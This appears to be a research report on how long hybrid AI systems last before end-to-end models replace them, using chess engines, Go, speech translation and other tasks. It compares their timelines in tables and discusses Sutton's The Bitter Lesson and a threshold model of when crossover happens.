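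By July 2023, keeping the old evaluation formula alongside the neural network made Stockfish only slightly stronger. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing the formula lowered its rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points, and the developers took it out. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. That release also added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to decide, much as the old formula had been used. Stockfish 19 removed that network too, because it had played some positions badly.

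Board features, by contrast, became more elaborate. AlphaZero had learned from little more than the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish's first network also used basic inputs. But in 2026, Stockfish 18 gave its network additional inputs for which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. In an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second, it can evidently take less computation to supply a useful fact as an input than to make the network large enough to derive it.

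### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) tried to remove the search directly in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict those evaluations. The network played whichever move it rated highest.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Engines probably exploit tactical mistakes that most people miss in a fast game, so the human rating is a poor measure of how much of the search the network had learned to replace.

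The searchless player also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without making progress, and because its input didn't include earlier positions, it could repeat moves into a draw. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in these overwhelmingly won positions. The player thus needed a search engine both for its training data and to finish some games.

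*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, gives examples of what a large chess network can recognise. In one, the network found the only move that kept a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw indefinitely. Fortresses are hard for a search because nothing changes within the moves it can examine. Large networks and deep searches thus have different strengths, and the best engines still combine a network with a search.

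### The engines of 2025 and 2026

Stockfish beat Leela again in the 2025 final. In 2026, a newcomer called Reckless, which also combines a small network with a fast search, kept Leela out of the final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the standings of the round before the final as Stockfish 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31. Stockfish then won the final 59–41.

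Rating lists show a closer race. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives these ratings for chess with shuffled starting positions:

| Engine | Elo | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4,101 | 8 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4,093 | 9 |
| Torch v4 | 4,081 | 8 |
| Leela 0.32.1 | 4,080 | 21 |

These differences are too small to establish an order, and Stockfish 19 was only starting its tests. The result also depends on the hardware and time allowed. Rebel's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a hobbyist's list based on fast games, puts Leela four points ahead of Stockfish 18, although Stockfish scored 50.7 percent in their 3,000 games against each other. Leela's design is still competitive, and it also depends on search.

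### Search outlasts every other part

| Part | When Go programs learned it | When chess programs learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Move choice | 2014 from human games; 2017 from self-play | 2017 in AlphaZero; still engineered in Stockfish |
| Evaluation | 2016 alongside simulated games; 2017 alone | 2017 in AlphaZero; 2020 in Stockfish, and alone from 2023 |
| Board features | 2017 | 2017 in AlphaZero; Stockfish added designed ones in 2026 |
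| Rules | 2019 in MuZero | 2019 in MuZero |
| Search | not learned | not learned |

Neither Go nor chess has reached the benchmark crossover under the strict definition, because no single trained model has beaten the best hybrid without a separate search. The leftover-part test is less clear, since a Go or chess network still plays sensible moves without search. But without search, AlphaGo's networks lost most of their advantage over earlier programs, so this report counts AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as hybrids.

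| Event | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| First hybrid win | 2016 | 2017 in a private match; 2019 in a public final |
| First end-to-end system | 2014, trained on human moves with some designed inputs | 2024, trained on Stockfish's evaluations; earlier networks could also play without search |
| Benchmark crossover | none known by October 2026 | none by October 2026 |
| Deployment crossover | none known | none known; Stockfish remains a hybrid |
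| Last-part removal | none; AlphaGo Zero kept only search and rules in 2017 | none; Stockfish's hand-written evaluation went in 2023 |

The hybrid stage has not ended in either game, so its full length is unknown. So far it has lasted more than ten years in Go and seven to nearly nine in chess, depending on whether AlphaZero's private match counts as the start.

Some people would call AlphaGo Zero end-to-end because one network had learned everything except the search and the rules. By that definition, the hybrid stage in Go lasted less than two years, from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. In chess there would have been no hybrid stage, since AlphaZero beat the classical engine before any hybrid did.

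Chess reversed the expected order. The engine with more learned parts took the lead first, then lost it in 2020 to one with more engineered parts. The new leader soon began using a neural network to evaluate positions but kept its own search, and it has won every championship season since.

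## Speech translation, where chained models still compete

In Go and chess, hand-written search has outlasted the other parts of the hybrid systems. Speech translation is the other case where end-to-end learning has not fully taken over, but every large part of its leading systems is already a trained model. It is still unsettled whether a single model should replace a chain of two or three.

### Arguments for the chain and for the single model

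A speech-translation cascade transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, while a direct model skips the transcript. As in the receipt app, errors from the first step carry into the next. The transcript also loses tone of voice, so a sarcastic "great job" reaches the translation model as praise. Running two models in sequence takes extra time, which matters most when the system has to translate while the speaker is still talking. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) adds that many languages, especially endangered ones, have no written form, so a recogniser can't transcribe them.

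The main argument for the cascade is that more data is available to train its separate parts. For its entry in a 2021 contest, described in *The HW-TSC's Offline Speech Translation Systems for IWSLT 2021 Evaluation* (2021), Huawei trained the recogniser on about 1.1 million transcribed recordings, or some 2,300 hours. It trained the translator on 27.7 million translated sentence pairs and another 521 million it produced by back-translation. Recordings paired with translations are much harder to find. The basic list of permitted training data in IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) has two collections of English speech with German translations and six of translated English–German text.

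Researchers usually trace direct models to papers by Alexandre Bérard and colleagues in 2016 and Ron Weiss and colleagues in 2017. By 2019 a direct model could beat a matching cascade, given enough training data.

### The contest from 2020 to 2023

The main public test is the yearly evaluation at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). Its offline task gives systems the whole recording before they start. Under the organisers' strict definition, an end-to-end model may not produce intermediate text, and every part it uses while translating must have been trained on the end-to-end task. They explicitly rule out rescoring with a separate language model, so the best version of Google's 2017 speech recogniser would have failed an equivalent test.

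Around 2020 and 2021, cascaded and direct models came close in performance. *ESPnet-ST IWSLT 2021 Offline Speech Translation System* (2021) reports a cascade that did about as well as one of the team's direct models, but the team declined to pick a winner because the cascade had more parameters. *The Volctrans Neural Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2021* (2021) reports that the team's direct models clearly beat its own cascades on the official 2021 test, which surprised the team.

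That result probably isn't a benchmark crossover. The same team had reached the opposite conclusion on another set of talks, and it suspected that the reference translations had favored its direct models. Those translations came from the TED website and may have been shortened to fit as subtitles, a style the direct models happened to match. The comparison also covered only that team's systems, not the best cascade in the field.

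A year later, *The YiTrans End-to-End Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2022 Offline Shared Task* (2022) reported a direct system that matched the team's cascade from English to German and scored within one point of it for Chinese. The cascade entry combined cascaded and direct models, which seemed to make different mistakes. Combining speech recognisers had helped in the same way a year earlier.

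The direct model did not take over within a year or two of 2022, though these results might have suggested it would. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* still described cascades as the state of the art for offline translation in October 2023, citing the contest's 2022 and 2023 results, and *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024) treats the best design as an open question.

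### The cascades of 2024 and after

In 2024 every entry in the offline task was a cascade. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024) calls this "an important change" from earlier years, when cascades and direct models had competed. The lack of direct entries shows what experienced teams expected to work, which is weaker evidence than direct models competing and losing. But on the 2023 test sets, the best English–German cascades of 2024 beat the best systems of 2023 by 1.5 to 4.4 BLEU points, so a direct model would have had to improve quickly to keep up.

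Large language models probably explain much of this. They arrived as text models, and a team could put one into a cascade without teaching it to process sound. The entry from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) had four steps:

- A recogniser produced several candidate transcripts.
- A language model with 7 billion parameters used them to write one better transcript.
- A translation model translated it.
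- A second copy of the language model, trained for a different job, edited the translation of the whole document to make it more coherent.

The last step helped less when the transcript was poor, so KIT left out the language models for two of the test sets.

The 2024 simultaneous task, where systems translate as the speaker talks, included both cascaded and direct systems. Huawei entered the only cascade, which came first by BLEU from English into German, Chinese and Japanese. As one would expect of a cascade, it also had the longest delays once computing time was included. For Czech to English, Huawei used a direct model and came last of three, behind a system the organisers had built from OpenAI's Whisper.

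For 2025, Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*, report on 32 teams in seven areas of speech translation. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*, summarise the 2024 and 2025 campaigns together as showing that cascades again outperform direct models across several language pairs and recording conditions, especially when they include a strong language model. (For 2024 that can't refer to the offline task, which had no direct entries to outperform.)

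The 2026 contest, held in San Diego in July, again admitted both designs, and direct models were improving. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026) reports a speech language model that translated better than the team's 2025 model in every language tested, even though it used a smaller and weaker language model. Sharipov Ortega and Macháček (2026), in *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, made a direct model translate live and beat baselines of similar size, not counting computing time. Neither result shows that direct models could beat the best cascade, because NAVER compared two direct models and the other paper compared its model with baselines of similar size. Cascades were still in use, and KIT's paper for the same contest, *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), describes one that transcribes speech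 and then gives the English text to a translation model with 12 billion parameters.

### Twenty-two systems on the same tests

The contest's entries change every year, so it is a poor way to compare designs. Papi and colleagues built a test suite, Hearing to Translate, to compare them directly. They ran 22 systems, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters, on 16 benchmarks covering 13 language pairs and nine conditions, such as background noise, accents and talks several minutes long.

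- Twelve were cascades, made by pairing each of four speech models with each of three language models.
- Four were the same speech models used alone, translating directly where they could.
- Six were speech language models, which attach a speech encoder to a large language model so that it receives the sound without a transcript.

Most speech benchmarks lack reference translations, so Papi and colleagues scored the output with trained models that estimate translation quality. The scores below run up to 100, and human judges would agree with a two-point difference about 90 percent of the time. Qwen3-Omni is a speech language model. The middle column shows the best of four extra cascades built on Qwen3, a text model from the same family.

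| General test | Best of the twelve cascades | Best cascade using Qwen3 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| FLEURS, into English | 92.8 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.4 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| European Parliament, from English | 92.5 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| European Parliament, into English | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
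| WMT online videos, from English | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

The best cascade leads in four rows and Qwen3-Omni in three, always by less than two points. With the language model held roughly constant, Qwen3-Omni leads in five of seven. This second comparison suggests that the transcript itself slightly harms translation. It is the better test of that because it removes most of the advantage a cascade gets from having a better language model.

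The table also slightly overstates how well cascades perform, because it shows the best one for each test, chosen after the fact. The cascades that do best on CoVoST2 use a speech model called Seamless, but they score below 37 on the online videos, where Qwen3-Omni scores 66.3.

Papi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cascades are the most reliable choice overall. Of the six speech language models, only Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral consistently performed about as well as the cascades, and the other four were often far behind. A small human evaluation supported this conclusion. Annotators scored 60 items in each of eight language pairs and gave a leading cascade 81.7 on average, Voxtral 80.4 and Seamless alone 78.3. The cascade came first in five of the eight pairs. Voxtral made ten omissions to the cascade's six, though these counts are too small to prove much.

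### Errors do pass down the chain, but tone is less clear

The results under difficult conditions test the old arguments separately.

The results on noisy speech support the argument about errors. All the systems lost at least 38 percent of their score when other people were talking in the background, but five of the six speech language models held up as well as the cascades or better. Papi and colleagues read the output and found that, under noise, the recognisers in the cascades often produced text that was not in the speech. The language model had no access to the recording, so it translated the false text and sometimes made the error worse.

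Speech language models also did well when speakers switched languages mid-sentence, though their lead over cascades could be tiny. On Mandarin conversations with English mixed in, Voxtral scored 79.1 and the best cascade 78.8.

On emotional speech, cascades were more robust than every direct system except Qwen3-Omni, even though their translators never received the tone of voice. One explanation is that current direct models make little use of tone. Another is that the scores are based on written text, which may hardly change when a system detects that the speaker is angry.

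Speech-to-speech translation is a better place to look for that, because the output has a tone of its own. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested whether systems carry over what a speaker is trying to do with their words. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale. That is a large gap, but because it compares a system with people, it doesn't favour either chained or end-to-end models.

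On long talks, most cascades lost little or nothing compared with short clips, while two speech language models lost more than 90 percent of their score. Voxtral, an exception among the speech language models, encodes the recording in chunks but joins them before the language model starts, so it can use the context of the whole talk. It was also up to 33 times faster than the slower of the leading cascades.

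### The closest case to an agent scaffold

In most of the other fields, a trained model replaced something people had written by hand, such as a pronunciation dictionary or a rule for deleting boxes. Those handwritten parts improved slowly, if at all. In a speech-translation cascade, both halves are already trained models, and the only engineered parts are the split between them and the text passed from one to the other.

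An agent scaffold is built much like a cascade. It calls a trained model several times, passes readable text from one call to the next, and sometimes uses a second model to check or rewrite the result. KIT's four-step entry of 2024 could almost be called a scaffold. A better language model can improve both direct systems and cascades, but a cascade benefits as soon as the model is plugged in, whereas a direct system benefits only after the model has been trained on speech. Cascades can therefore regain ground they had nearly lost, as seems to have happened between 2022 and 2024.

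Speech translation is only partly comparable to agent scaffolding. A cascade runs its steps in a fixed order and produces one clear output, while many agents choose their next step and act on files or websites. A direct translation model also has to learn from recordings paired with translations, which are scarce, and a model learning to work without a scaffold may not face a similar shortage.

### Dates so far

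| Event | Date in speech translation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First hybrid win | 2015 | Neural translation of talks beat phrase-based translation that year, but this concerns only the second step; recognisers had used deep networks since 2010 |
| First end-to-end system | 2016 or 2017 | Depends on how large a test counts as realistic |
| Benchmark crossover | None overall by the end of 2025 | Near-ties in 2021 and 2022; small leads on some general tests in 2025 |
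| Deployment crossover | Unknown | Papers on the contest don't cover products |
| Last-part removal | None | Leading systems still pass a transcript between models |

The hybrid stage is best described as over for noisy speech but continuing for speech translation as a whole. A literal reading of the benchmark-crossover rule might date the end to 2025, because Voxtral scored 94.7 on FLEURS from English and the best cascade scored 93.6. But that margin is below the two points that people reliably notice, the training data differed, and cascades won other general tests in the same study. The case is therefore censored, with a duration so far of ten years or more counting from 2015, or about fifteen counting from the deep recognisers of 2010.

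Counting only the finished cases, which lasted at most about ten years, would misleadingly suggest that every hybrid is replaced within a decade. Using one team's surprising result in 2021 to record speech translation as a finished, six-year stage would have been just as misleading, because three years later the offline contest had no direct models.

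## Whether the cases share an order and a lag

Speech translation, Go and chess are still in a hybrid stage with no known end. The hybrid stage has ended in speech recognition, text translation, object detection and stereo depth, and image classification never had one.

| Task | First hybrid win | First end-to-end system | Benchmark crossover | Deployment crossover | Last-part removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
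| Speech recognition | 2010 | 2014 | 2017 on Google's data, 2020 on public data | after 2021 | not by 2023 |
| Text translation | 2006, or 2014 for large gains | 2014 | 2016 | from late 2016 | 2016–2017 |
| Image classification | none | 2012 | 2012 | unknown | 2012 |
| Object detection | 2013 | 2020 | 2022, or 2023 at video speed | unknown, unlikely before 2024 | 2022, or 2024 in YOLO |
| Stereo depth | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | unknown | 2017 |
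| Go | 2016 | 2014 | none by October 2026 | none | none |
| Chess | 2017, or 2019 in public | 2024 | none by October 2026 | none | none |
| Speech translation | 2015 | 2016–2017 | none by the end of 2025 | unknown | none |

### Testing a common order

A natural guess at the common order has six steps:

1. Neural networks supply features to an older system or rescore its output.
2. A network replaces one engineered component.
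3. An end-to-end system works, but loses to the hybrid.
4. An end-to-end system beats the best hybrid.
5. Large products switch.
6. The last engineered part disappears.

| Task | Features or rescoring | Replaced component | Weaker end-to-end system | Crossover | Deployment | Last part gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2000 | 1990, again in 2010 | 2014 | 2017–2020 | began 2019 | not by 2023 |
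| Text translation | 2006 | no clear case | 2014 | 2016 | late 2016 | about the time of the crossover |
| Image classification | 2013, after the crossover | skipped | skipped | 2012 | unknown | at the crossover |
| Object detection | 2013 | 2015 | 2020 | 2022–2023 | unknown | at the crossover, then reversed in some YOLO versions |
| Stereo depth | skipped | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | unknown | at the crossover |
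| Go | skipped | 2016 | 2014 | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Chess | skipped | 2017 | 2024 | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Speech translation | inherited from its two halves | 2010 and 2015 | 2016–2017 | not reached; near-ties in 2021–2022 | unknown | not reached |

No task is known to have gone through all six steps in this order. Object detection came closest, going through the first four in sequence. Speech recognition reversed the first two steps. Networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures in 1990, ten years before tandem features appeared. Text translation systems mostly added networks to the weighted sum as extra features and kept the phrase table. Go had networks that played without search before it had a winning hybrid.

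The proposed order seems to put the removal of the last engineered part too late. In four of the five finished cases, that part was removed at about the same time as the crossover. Speech recognition is the only case in which an engineered part clearly outlasted the crossover. Object detection belongs with the four only if Faster R-CNN is treated as a hybrid. If it counts as end-to-end, the last engineered part was removed well after the crossover, as the proposed order requires.

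Part of the order was nearly guaranteed, because the first end-to-end system can't arrive after the first end-to-end win, and companies seldom switch to a system that still performs worse. That leaves two claims to test. The first is that hybrids won before a working end-to-end system existed, which holds for six of the eight tasks, all but Go and image classification. (For text translation, this depends on starting the case in 2006.) The second is that end-to-end systems started out weaker, which holds for every task except image classification. The early gap was wide in speech recognition. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) reports a word error rate of 14.1 percent for an attention model without a dictionary or language model, against 8.0 percent for Google's best hybrid on the same recordings.

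### Three lags that people confuse

The time end-to-end learning took in speech recognition can be counted as seven, three or two years, depending on which events are measured. Google's crossover in 2017 came seven years after the first hybrid win and three years after the first end-to-end system. Google's first product came two years after the crossover.

| Task | First hybrid win to crossover | First end-to-end system to crossover | Crossover to deployment |
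|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7–10 years | 3–6 years | 2 years for Google's first phone; more than 4 for the industry |
| Text translation | 10 years, or 2 from 2014 | 2 years | under 1 year |
| Image classification | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| Object detection | 9–10 years | 2–3 years | unknown |
| Stereo depth | 3 years | 2 years | unknown |
| Go | more than 10 years so far | nearly 12 years so far | not reached |
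| Chess | 7 to nearly 9 years so far | more than 2 years so far | not reached |
| Speech translation | at least 10 years so far | at least 8 years so far | not reached |

Among the finished cases, the lag from the first end-to-end system to the crossover varies least. With the earliest crossover dates, it ranges from 0 to 3 years, with a median of 2. With the safer dates, the longest lag is 6 years and the median is still 2.

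The two-year lag doesn't reliably predict when end-to-end learning will replace a hybrid system. Nearly twelve years have passed since the first searchless networks in Go, and at least eight since the first direct models in speech translation, without that replacement happening. The definition also shortens the lag because it excludes toy versions, and a system that can handle the realistic task is usually fairly close to competitive. Counting from the toy translators of 1997 gives a lag of 19 years instead of 2.

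Deployment lags can't be ranked because only text translation has both dates. Speech recognition does show that one company's switch can be far from an industry-wide one. *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Google phone recogniser beat a conventional model on speed and accuracy in several categories. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, Google first put a streaming end-to-end model into a product in 2019, on the Pixel 4 phone. That model still relied on an engineered method for favouring relevant phrases, which they call critical for accuracy on diverse queries.

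The same survey says that in 2023 commercial systems still didn't fully reflect the dominance of end-to-end models in research. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) says most commercial services use hybrids, but it cites Li's 2021 survey for this. It therefore doesn't provide new evidence about 2024, and the date when the switch ended remains unknown.

### How far the median moves

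The length of the hybrid stage depends heavily on the dates chosen. These are the medians for the five finished cases, with image classification counted as zero and the range in brackets.

| Start | To the earliest crossover date | To the safest crossover date | To last-part removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neural part in the system | 9 years (0–27) | 10 years (0–30) | 9 years (0 to more than 33) |
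| First hybrid win | 7 years (0–10) | 10 years (0–10) | 9 years (0 to more than 13) |
| First large gain that many groups noticed | 3 years (0–9) | 3 years (0–10) | 3 years (0 to more than 13) |

The top row differs from the middle one only in starting speech recognition in 1990. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) supports the middle row's later date, since it describes the 1990s hybrids as close to, but not better than, the best systems of their day.

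The bottom row differs from the middle one only in text translation, which starts in 2014 instead of 2006. That change reduces the median in the middle column from 10 years to 3. Counting Faster R-CNN as end-to-end also reduces the median in the first column from 7 years to 3. These medians are a poor basis for a forecast because one disputed date can cut them by more than half.

Adding the unfinished cases makes the median steadier, because a median depends on the order of the values, not their exact size. The finished stages lasted 0, 3, 7, 9 and 10 years from the first hybrid win to the earliest crossover. Chess has reached nearly 9 years, counted from AlphaZero's private match, and Go and speech translation have each passed 10. The median of all eight therefore lies between 8.9 and 9.5 years, however long those three continue. With all eight included, counting text translation from 2014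 lowers the median only to about 8.

Eight to nine years is therefore the better central figure, but individual tasks range from no hybrid stage to one that has lasted more than ten years and shows no sign of ending. The cases have no common lag and share at most a rough upper scale.

### *The Bitter Lesson*

The best-known claim that AI history follows a general pattern comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). He argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He sums up the history in four steps, and the eight tasks support some of these steps better than others.

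In all eight tasks, researchers tried to build their knowledge into their systems, in forms ranging from pronunciation dictionaries to hand-written chess evaluations. It would be hard, though, to find an old field of AI where they didn't.

The knowledge helps in the short term. Mostly it did, as when the early end-to-end translators and box predictors lost to hybrids.

The claim that the knowledge-based approach plateaus in the long run and even holds back progress fits Edinburgh's phrase-based translator, which was barely improving by the time neural systems passed it. The claim fits hybrids much less well. They were still improving in speech recognition and stereo depth when end-to-end systems passed them, and they are still improving in chess.

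In the essay's account, a breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Learning did replace the older methods in speech recognition, text translation and vision, but in most of these tasks it was first added as a component of the old system, a stage the essay omits.

Sutton counts search among the methods that win, so a chess engine that keeps its search doesn't contradict him, though it does contradict the claim that a single trained model always takes over. The threat inputs that Stockfish's developers added in 2026 are a better counterexample to Sutton because they encode human knowledge about chess.

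What counts as engineered also changes over time. Sutton describes hidden Markov models as the general, computation-heavy method that beat expert knowledge in speech recognition in the 1970s, but forty years later end-to-end models removed them as engineered structure. He also lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks keep. Lydia Nottingham, in a blog post on the essay, cites the 2020 Vision Transformer as an example of the lesson because it did without convolution. Since a general method can later become the hand-engineered part that gets removed, it is hard to say in advance which parts of a current system the lesson implies will be replaced.

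Sutton's essay predicts a direction of change but no time span. Sutton writes that much more computing power arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", that Go followed chess after a further 20 years, and that statistics took over language processing "gradually over decades". These phrases are loose enough to fit every lag in the table, including the stages that haven't ended, so a forecaster has to get dates from another source.

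### Whose knowledge?

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates two readings of the essay. The "soft" reading is the historical claim that approaches that relied on human knowledge have lost to those that relied on computation. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, which Rogers doubts many language researchers seriously believe.

She objects mainly to applying the soft reading to large language models. Sutton wrote about the knowledge that researchers build into a system. But human knowledge can also enter through the training data, and language models need enormous amounts of human-written text.

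Rogers argues in an ICLR blog post that the analogy with board games hides this. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to learn from, while a language model has to learn from what people have written, whatever its quality. She argues that artificial text helps a model with the form of an answer but can't supply new facts. She also compares choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing rules by hand.

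The finished cases give her considerable support. End-to-end systems won with labelled photographs, hand-drawn boxes, transcribed speech and human translations, so people supplied examples instead of rules. Stereo depth is a partial exception, because GC-Net did much of its learning from computer-generated scenes. In Go and chess, the tasks where a program could learn from self-play alone, no single model has replaced search. However, her point doesn't change the dates, because the hybrids also learned from human examples and their engineered parts were still replaced.

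Sutton partly agrees. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the lesson, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

He also said that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and that "it doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

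A newer experiment suggests that the answer depends on which level of a system one looks at. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested AI agents that build models for monitoring the health of machines. Toolkits written by people did not change the agents' scores, and the agents' own designs outperformed published methods, much as Sutton would expect. Yet this general method succeeded by producing specialised models.

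### Do hybrids peak just before they go?

In all four tasks where a hybrid stage ended, hybrids were at or near their best when it did.

Speech recognition is the clearest case. In December 2017, the month Google published its crossover result, *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) still described end-to-end systems as generally worse than the best hybrids. Two years later, Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-based Acoustic Modeling for Hybrid Speech Recognition*, beat the best published hybrid on LibriSpeech by 19 to 26 percent with the standard language model, and claimed the overall record with a neural one. *Faster, Simpler and More Accurate Hybrid ASR Systems Using Wordpieces* (2020) claimed the record for a hybrid again in May 2020, the year the Conformer put end-to-end models clearly ahead. These late hybrid records are another reason to date the public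 crossover to 2020 rather than 2019. By 2023 the end-to-end lead had spread to telephone speech with only 300 hours of training data, for which Prabhavalkar and colleagues report error rates of 5.4 percent for the best end-to-end system and 6.6 percent for the best hybrid.

The other three look similar. The Russian–English translation hybrid set its record in the year of the crossover, stereo hybrids improved until shortly before GC-Net passed them, and DINO only narrowly beat the best detector that used non-maximum suppression.

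But the pattern has almost no predictive value. Any technology that improves every year reaches a new peak every year, not just in its last. Stockfish and the speech-translation cascades have also kept improving, and no end-to-end system has replaced them.

The end-to-end system's rate of improvement is probably a better signal. On Google's voice-search recordings, the end-to-end error rate fell from 14.1 percent in 2015 to 5.6 percent in 2017, a drop of 60 percent, while the hybrid system's fell from 8.0 to 6.7 percent, a drop of 16 percent. The test sets may differ, so the comparison is rough. Even this signal can mislead, as it did with direct speech translation around 2022.

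### Fields that became examples because they ended

All of these figures share a selection problem. Speech recognition, translation and image recognition are famous examples of end-to-end learning because end-to-end learning won there. Nottingham writes that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight". She lists five victories, including protein structure prediction, and leaves five counterexamples for later posts. Sutton presents all four main cases in his essay as wins for general methods.

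Suppose 20 fields adopt hybrids in the same year. Fifteen years later, end-to-end systems have replaced them in eight fields, after 2 to 10 years, and the other twelve still use hybrids. A historian who collects the well-known transitions finds those eight and reports that end-to-end learning always replaces hybrids, usually within a decade. Across all 20 fields, it has replaced them in 40 percent, and the median hybrid stage is longer than 15 years. Dating the eight transitions more carefully wouldn't correct either error.

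Including Go, chess and speech translation helps somewhat, but those are also prominent fields with public contests and a long record of published scores. A factory inspection system that has worked well for twelve years by combining a neural network with hand-written rules is unlikely to appear in a history of AI.

The cases also aren't independent. Text translation, stereo depth and speech recognition at Google all crossed over in 2016 or 2017, although their hybrid stages began in 2006, 2014 and 2010 respectively. Methods also spread between fields, as when speech researchers adopted attention models after they had become popular in translation. The three crossovers seem to reflect shared progress more than they provide separate measurements of how long a hybrid lasts, so the eight tasks provide less evidence than their number suggests.

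## What made some hybrid stages longer than others

Several tasks crossed over at about the same time, but their hybrid stages varied widely in length. The stage lasted three years for stereo depth and nine or ten for object detection, although both tasks start from photographs and both hybrids used convolutional networks. One explanation is that end-to-end learning needs a certain amount of data, model capacity and computing power to outperform hybrids, and that harder tasks need more.

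### The threshold argument

The argument has four premises.

1. With few training examples, a small model and little computing power, a structured system usually does better. An engineer who cuts a task into parts supplies knowledge that an end-to-end model has to learn from examples.
2. Every task has some level of data, capacity and computing power above which an end-to-end system does better, at least on inputs that resemble its training data. One reason is that the engineer's cuts can lose information, as a transcript loses tone of voice.
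3. Harder tasks have higher levels.
4. Data, capacity and computing power all keep growing.

If all four are true, structured systems lead on the hardest tasks at any given time, while end-to-end models overtake them on easier tasks one after another. Engineers then use those end-to-end models as components of structured systems for even harder tasks. This happened in speech, where end-to-end recognisers became the first step of some translation cascades. Agent scaffolds could be a newer example.

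The argument also gives a rough formula for waiting times. Suppose an end-to-end system needs an amount θ of computing power to win a task, today's systems use R, and that amount grows by a factor g each year. The end-to-end system then wins after

log(θ / R) / log g

years. If computing power doubles every year and the task needs a hundred times today's amount, the wait is 6.6 years. If the task needs a thousand times as much, the wait is 10 years.

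A hybrid stage also has a threshold at its start, because a network has to be good enough to improve the old system. How long the stage lasts depends on the gap between the two thresholds, so even a hard task can have a short hybrid stage. In image classification, which had a very short pipeline, the thresholds were almost the same.

The comparison has to be task by task. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. A network that handles many tasks marks a crossover only if it beats the best structured system on at least one of them.

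Premise 2 is open to doubt. Nobody has found such a level for Go or chess, and if one exists, it may be too high to matter. A sceptic could also argue that a chain of specialised models can do anything one large model can, and that the large model only seems simpler because its inner workings are hard to see.

If "harder" in premise 3 only means that hybrids still win, the argument explains every case in hindsight and predicts nothing. It needs a separate measure of difficulty, and the obvious ones don't work well. People find judging depth and spotting objects equally effortless, yet the two hybrid stages differed in length by at least six years. Output size doesn't help either, because a stereo network has to produce a number for every pixel and a detector only a few boxes.

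### How much text a neural translator needs

The best direct evidence for a threshold comes from *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017). They trained English–Spanish translation systems on 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, then on half of that, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. At each size they compared a neural system with two phrase-based systems. One phrase-based system's language model was built from the same translated text, and the other's from 2 billion words of additional Spanish.

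| English words in the training data | Phrase-based, BLEU | Phrase-based with large language model, BLEU | Neural, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural translator overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data. It overtook the phrase-based system with a large language model somewhere between 96 and 193 million. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the competing system as well as the task, and here a better language model raised it roughly tenfold.

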